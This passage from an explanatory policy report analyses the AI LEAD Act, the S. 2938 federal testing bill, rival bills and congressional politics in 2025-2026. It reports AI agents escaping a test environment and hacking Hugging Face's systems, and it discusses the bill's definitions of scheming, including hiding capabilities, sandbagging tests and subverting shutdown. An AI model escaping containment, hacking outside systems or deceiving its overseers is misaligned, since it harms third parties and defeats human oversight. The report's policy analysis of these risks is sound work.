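If the large developer were foreign, it would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering its model there, and the Attorney General could seek a court order against it if it did not. But an agent only makes a foreign company easier to sue. If a court lacked jurisdiction over the developer, or the developer could not "be made to answer for the harm", the deployer could be liable instead. An American start-up that built its app on DeepSeek's free weights might therefore have to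 pay for defects in a model it did not make, and its right to recover the money from DeepSeek could prove worthless. This is a much milder deterrent to using Chinese models than S. 321, and probably a more practical one.

### Harm that has already happened

The bill would apply to any lawsuit "commenced on or after" its enactment, even if the harm came earlier. If the boy's seizure had happened in 2025 and the bill became law in 2027, his parents could still use it, unless they had sued before then. Garcia and Raine both sued before the hearing, so the bill would not apply to the cases that inspired it.

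Barnes & Thornburg object that applying new rules to old conduct raises concerns about fairness and due process. The Supreme Court has generally allowed Congress to create civil liability for past conduct if the law has a rational purpose. In 1976 it upheld a law that made mine operators compensate workers who had left the industry years before, but in 1998 it struck down another retroactive law as applied to a company that had long since stopped mining coal. The fairness objection is strongest against the fourth route, strict liability. Careless companies were already breaking a legal duty in 2024, but strict liability would also cover companies that took every possible care and could have avoided it only by not selling the product.

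By contrast, the European Union's new product-liability directive, which explicitly covers software, applies only to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026.

### The case for the bill and against it

The sponsors mainly argue that a company that has to pay for injuries has a reason to look for dangers before release. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* contends that consumers now have "no clear path to accountability", whether for companion chatbots or for bad medical, legal and financial advice. Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI compared the bill with Congress's decision to shield social media companies under Section 230, which he considers a mistake Congress should not repeat.

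Victims already have some legal recourse, so the claim that they have no path is too strong. By August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and other harm, according to Axios. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several cases against AI companies, thought existing law could do much of what the bill is meant to do. The bill would still spare families from having to argue that a chatbot is a product. That argument can take a year or more, and families can win it in one state and lose it in another.

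Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* makes the libertarian case against the bill, predicting that developers would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools" that they could otherwise use to keep America's lead in AI. The sponsors reply, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, that the bill prescribes no particular steps and leaves companies free to innovate. That flexibility has also drawn criticism, with Barnes & Thornburg reporting complaints that the standards are too vague to guide anyone. The bill does not contain the "clear, transparent standards for responsible development" that Bria AI, one of the few AI companies to endorse it, praised it for creating.

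A better version of the innovation argument is that liability could discourage developers from offering useful features. The developer of a companion app earns nothing extra when the app persuades a hundred lonely teenagers to see a doctor, but pays in full for the one it harms. The developer may therefore decide that the app should refuse to discuss medicine at all. The alternative-design test partly answers this objection, because a design that removed most of an app's usefulness would hardly be reasonable. If the test doesn't apply to strict liability, the objection is a strong one, but the sponsors could answer it by correcting one cross-reference in the bill.

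Barnes & Thornburg also doubts that product liability law fits systems that learn, because liability under the bill depends on whether a defect existed "at the time of sale or distribution". This is a serious problem for a model that its developer updates every few weeks, though a court could treat each update as a new distribution. It is less serious for a chatbot that adapts to its user, because the ability to adapt is part of the original design.

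The hardest objection to the bill concerns free speech. Its definition of harm includes emotional distress and "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". Reason notes that courts have protected social media companies from a duty of care over the speech their algorithms select, and have not decided what protection chatbots deserve. The bill's findings state that it sets product rules "without implicating expressive speech", but that statement can't settle the constitutional question. The distinction in Garcia's case partly answers the objection, because the boy's parents could challenge the absence of age checks, or the setting that prolonged conversations, without challenging any opinion. But their best evidence is what the chatbot told him about his medicine, which the company would call speech.

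### What became of it

The Senate referred S. 2937 to the Judiciary Committee on the day Durbin introduced it. In June 2026 BillTrack50 still listed that referral as the last action, and there is no record of a markup. PolicyRisk lists the Democrat Peter Welch and the independent Angus King as cosponsors from March 18, 2026, and Marsha Blackburn from the next day. Blackburn had just released the nearly 300-page draft of her own AI bill. According to Alston & Bird, her draft also defines liability for developers and deployers and requires foreign developers to register. Durbin did not seek reelection in 2026, so someone else will have to lead any new version of S. 2937.

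Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 in response to the same tragedies. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. The bill had five sponsors on its first day, while S. 2937 took almost six months to reach five. A ban is easier to explain than a theory of product defects, and it would have kept the boy off the app.

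### Agents that hack

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) puts the number of agents in the hundreds, and other accounts go as high as about 1,200. Other companies also disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. On September 30, Hawley held a hearing on these attacks in his subcommittee on disaster management.

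"At the end of the day, they're a product," he said of the agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He argued that those who make one recklessly should pay for the damage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend. The Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, a position closer to Trump's opposition to new regulation, while Blumenthal urged support for S. 2938, the testing bill.

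S. 2937 would have been of little use to Hugging Face, which could not have sued under it because it is a company. The agents had also escaped from a test environment, and a standard based on defects at the time of sale would not fit a model that OpenAI had not yet sold or distributed. Either problem would be easy to fix, but the bill was written with customers in mind, and the victim in this case had bought nothing.

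Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers could already reach some of these incidents. Criminal hacking law is less suitable because it often requires intent, which is hard to find when no human meant to break in. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for serious physical injury or death connected with an AI cyber incident. He also proposed a private right of action (a right for individuals, not only the government, to sue) under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. His strict liability is much narrower than the bill's. It would cover a patient's death if agents shut down a hospital, but not the theft of Hugging Face's data.

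The AI Agent Accountability Act, by Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, would amend the same hacking law. The fullest summary of the bill is *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, by the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026). Operators of AI agents would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.

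Hawley had spoken of "reckless" design, but "should have known" is a negligence standard, which is lower than recklessness. The bill is therefore weaker than strict liability in civil cases but unusually severe in criminal ones, because a developer could be prosecuted for a danger it had merely overlooked. Murphy said that executives might go to prison. Since the leading models can all now hack, most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

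Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that the two senators had introduced the bill. That was probably premature, since Hawley's press release that day, reproduced by Targeted News Service, says only that they "announced" it, and LaCasse wrote the next day that they planned to introduce it. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, on October 7 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a related bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

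## The bill to require federal testing of the most powerful AI models

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on September 29, 2025, the same day as the liability bill. Their 2023 framework had proposed licensing AI developers. The bill would instead create a testing program in the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design America's nuclear weapons, and require the developers of the largest models to take part.

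Blumenthal wanted a federal body "on the lookout" for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office. Hawley said the testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks". The bill would give the department a great deal of information but very little power to act on it.

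### Which models it would cover

The bill applies to "advanced" AI systems, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the early 2020s, can do about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would need nearly four months to reach the threshold. Joe Biden used the same threshold in a 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked. So does a California safety law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on the day Hawley introduced his bill.

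The threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows before a training run starts roughly how much computing it will take. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek's R1, the model that prompted Hawley's China bill, was probably trained with about a thirtieth of the threshold amount. As training methods improve, more models as capable as today's best will fall below the threshold, and as chips get cheaper, ordinary commercial models will exceed it.

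The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Like any other law, the resolution would need to pass both chambers and get the president's signature, and the bill provides no fast track around the Senate's usual 60 votes. Republicans have long wanted a similar check on all major regulations. The requirement would stop a secretary from extending the program to small companies alone, without Congress, but it would also make an outdated threshold very hard to fix.

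Some small companies would still be covered because, as in the liability bill, anyone who "substantially modifies" a system counts as a developer. A start-up that retrained a very large open-weight model to read medical scans could have the same duties as the company that built it.

### What developers would have to do

A developer would have to "participate in the program" and give the secretary, on request, any materials needed for it. These could include the model's code, training data and weights. The duty would begin when the developer took steps to start a training run, possibly months before the model was finished and ready to test.

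The minimum fine is $1 million a day. If a company finished a model above the threshold and withheld the weights for 30 days after the department asked for them, it would owe at least $30 million, even if it had not released the model. If it had been selling the model during those 30 days, it would also have broken the bill's ban on release, and the government might ask for $60 million. The bill sets no maximum fine, and it does not specify whether the two fines add up, who would impose them, or whether an innocent mistake would count.

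The release ban applies only to a developer that does not take part in the program or withholds what the secretary has requested. No clause requires a model to pass a test, or requires the department to finish testing before the release. Press accounts nonetheless often described the bill as requiring the government's approval. Reason wrote of "testing and approval before deployment", and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that developers would have to submit their models for testing before marketing them.

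If the department found that a model would readily help a terrorist make nerve gas, it would have to report the risk to the developer and could recommend safeguards. The developer could still release the model immediately without violating the bill.

The ban also does not apply to models that a company uses only internally, because it covers only access "outside the custody of the developer", including the release of open weights. It would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The department could still have asked for their model beforehand, because the duty to participate does not depend on release.

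### What the program would look for

The department would have 90 days to set up the program, which would offer classified tests to estimate how likely each model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". Teams of attackers would try to defeat each model's safeguards with techniques at least as good as those sophisticated criminals might use. Independent outsiders would also assess the models where feasible.

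An adverse AI incident is one that involves any of the following, or an attempt at it:

- a "loss-of-control scenario"
- a risk that a foreign adversary, terrorist group or other enemy will turn the system into a weapon
- a threat to critical infrastructure
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- "scheming behavior"

The bill's definition of loss of control covers the usual meaning, that people can no longer stop an AI system, but also any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, deviates from its rules or operates beyond its intended scope. A customer-service chatbot that refunds $80 when told to refund no more than $50 meets the definition, as does a recipe assistant that answers a question about divorce. Only the last item in the definition, a catch-all for other unpredictable behavior, requires harm to humanity.

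The bill defines scheming as behavior "to deceive human designers or operators", such as hiding capabilities or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism. Such behavior is a serious concern for a testing program because a model that deliberately did badly in tests could seem safer than it was. But the definition has no exception for deception that designers request, so it would also cover a model that bluffed an engineer in a game of poker.

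These definitions would do more harm in a criminal statute than in S. 2938, which would have the department measure adverse incidents but would not fine developers for them. They could still make the department's statistics useless. Almost every model sometimes disobeys an instruction, so the department could truthfully report that the likelihood of a loss-of-control scenario was close to 100 percent for all of them. It would need to define narrower categories of its own to give Congress useful information.

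The labor-market item has a different problem, which is that a laboratory test can show that a model is able to do a paralegal's work, but not how many paralegals will lose their jobs. That depends on employers, prices and demand for legal work. The problem remains whether the bill requires damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets all at once, as the "and" literally means, or treats them as separate threats, as Blumenthal's statement does.

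### The report to Congress and the nationalization clause

Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it at least once a year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. It would also have to outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. Licensing, which Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023, would still need another act of Congress.

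The program would develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", if it seemed likely to arise. Superintelligence usually means ability far beyond that of humans, but the bill's definition only requires a system to match people at most cognitive tasks, work autonomously for long periods toward broad goals, and "potentially" be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The department might therefore have to take the possibility seriously much sooner than it would under the usual meaning.

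The clause would not authorize the government to take over a company. Congress would have to pass another law to allow that. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authorization from Congress. The department would have to study nationalization, but it might conclude that nationalization is a bad idea.

The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The duty to participate and the release ban are in a separate section with no end date. If the program lapsed, a literal reading of the bill would bar developers from releasing anything, because they could not participate in a program that no longer existed. A court would surely reject that reading, but one more sentence in the bill could have ruled it out.

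### The objections

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) acknowledged that the bill gives the department no regulatory powers, but argued that compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounts to "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation.

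Ball's description is wrong about how the bill would ordinarily work, since the department could not reject a model for being dangerous. But the bill never defines "participate" and doesn't limit how much the secretary may request or how long testing may take. A hostile secretary could keep asking for more data and treat the developer as noncompliant until the data arrived. The developer could sue, but a delay of several months would be costly even if it won. The sponsors could answer much of this objection by defining "participate" and setting a deadline for testing.

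Giving the department a model's weights creates a security risk, because anyone who steals them has the model and each additional copy is another target. The department has long experience of guarding nuclear secrets, but in July 2025 hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to reach systems at the department's nuclear weapons agency, although no classified information is known to have been lost. The bill makes the testing classified but sets no security standard for the materials. It does not require the department to take a copy of the model, so officials could test it on the developer's computers. The risk of theft hardly matters for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights.

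The bill also provides no new money. Congress often creates a program in one law and funds it in another, and the secretary could request more money in the plan. Still, expert attackers are expensive, and 90 days is very little time to recruit them with an existing budget.

The objection with the most political support is that regulation would help China. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted that the White House was already warning of this when the senators introduced the bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson later said that with a moratorium on AI development, "we will lose our edge to China". That is a reasonable argument against a moratorium, but S. 2938 would not impose one. A company that cooperated could keep training and selling models, and the main burden would be staff time and any delay the department caused.

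Trump made a related claim in September 2026, saying President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. But since 2023 China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register many public chatbots with the authorities, although the assessment mostly covers political content.

The bill has a gap that could favor Chinese developers. Its release ban applies only to a model's developer, so an American cloud company could host a large, unmodified Chinese open-weight model without joining the program. The Chinese developer would have to join if it released the model for use in American commerce, but the department would struggle to collect a fine from a company in China.

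### The administration's own system

While S. 2938 sat in committee, the executive branch began doing some of what the bill proposes. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but a licensing system followed in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

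The government had thus pulled models from the market, which S. 2938 would not empower the Energy Department to do. In August a group of senators asked the administration to explain its policy within 30 days. They argued that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating the most advanced models "requires a statutory framework" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its voluntary framework.

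Hawley said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally, but wanted "a little more process around it". His bill would require companies to cooperate and guarantee Congress a yearly report. It would not limit the use of export controls, so it would not protect a company in Anthropic's position from another forced withdrawal.

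### The rival bills

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The main rivals to S. 2938 differ from it most on whether the government may stop a model and whether federal law should override state law (preemption).

In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed that large developers publish safety frameworks, with information on whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". Trahan wanted the Commerce Department to oversee this "out in the open where the public can see it", whereas S. 2938 relies on classified tests. Their bill would also preempt state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft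 proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed a bill that goes further on shutting models down. It would require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the bill was released in July, days after the break-in at Hugging Face became a political issue.

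The most likely legislative vehicle in the Senate was a bill that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, with the support of the Republican majority leader, John Thune. According to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), the negotiators considered making companies responsible for designing safe products and giving the federal courts a role. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would both allow the federal government to block models and preempt state AI laws.

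S. 2938 does not mention state law, while Hawley's data and liability bills expressly protect stronger state rules. A court could still find that a particular state requirement conflicted with the federal testing program. But the program is designed to gather evidence, so state rules have little to conflict with, and California's safety law would almost certainly survive. Leaving state laws in place suits Hawley, but it gives AI companies no reason to support his bill, which would add a federal duty without removing any state ones.

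### The push for a vote in September 2026

In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products might threaten human survival. Hawley and Blumenthal then wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on S. 2938. In the letter, the senators cited the swarms of AI agents that had hacked into outside systems and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

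Republican leaders mostly disagreed. Trump wrote on September 14 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Johnson said that the companies "can self-police", and signaled that the House would take no action before its six-week recess, which lasted until after the election. In the Senate, the Republican whip, John Barrasso, did not expect any AI proposal to be ready for a vote. Roll Call reported that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, dissented in part. He rejected the word "hoax" but wanted industry to write the first rules and Congress to put some of them into law.

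On September 29 Trump and the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord along those lines. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's findings, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to the accord, it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps", but for now a company that breaks its promise faces no fine. While an auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls, S. 2938 would let government experts examine the model itself, including in classified areas such as nuclear weapons, where few private auditors could judge the danger.

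The Senate negotiations had meanwhile stalled. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill might appear the following week. By September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar still had no agreement, and Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A week later, the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, released her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

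S. 2938 also depends on the Commerce Committee. The Senate referred it there but sent Hawley's other three bills to Judiciary, where he and Blumenthal both sit. Neither sits on Commerce. Marsha Blackburn, who chairs a Commerce subcommittee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested this might be enough to get the bill considered, unless industry opposition stopped it. In June, Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed the referral as the latest action and Blumenthal and Blackburn as the only cosponsors, and there is no record of a markup since. Newsweek reported that Republicans are about to lose control of the Senate. If they do, Cantwell would be the natural choice to chair Commerce. She has called for independent testing, and she opposes preempting state laws if the federal standard is too weak.
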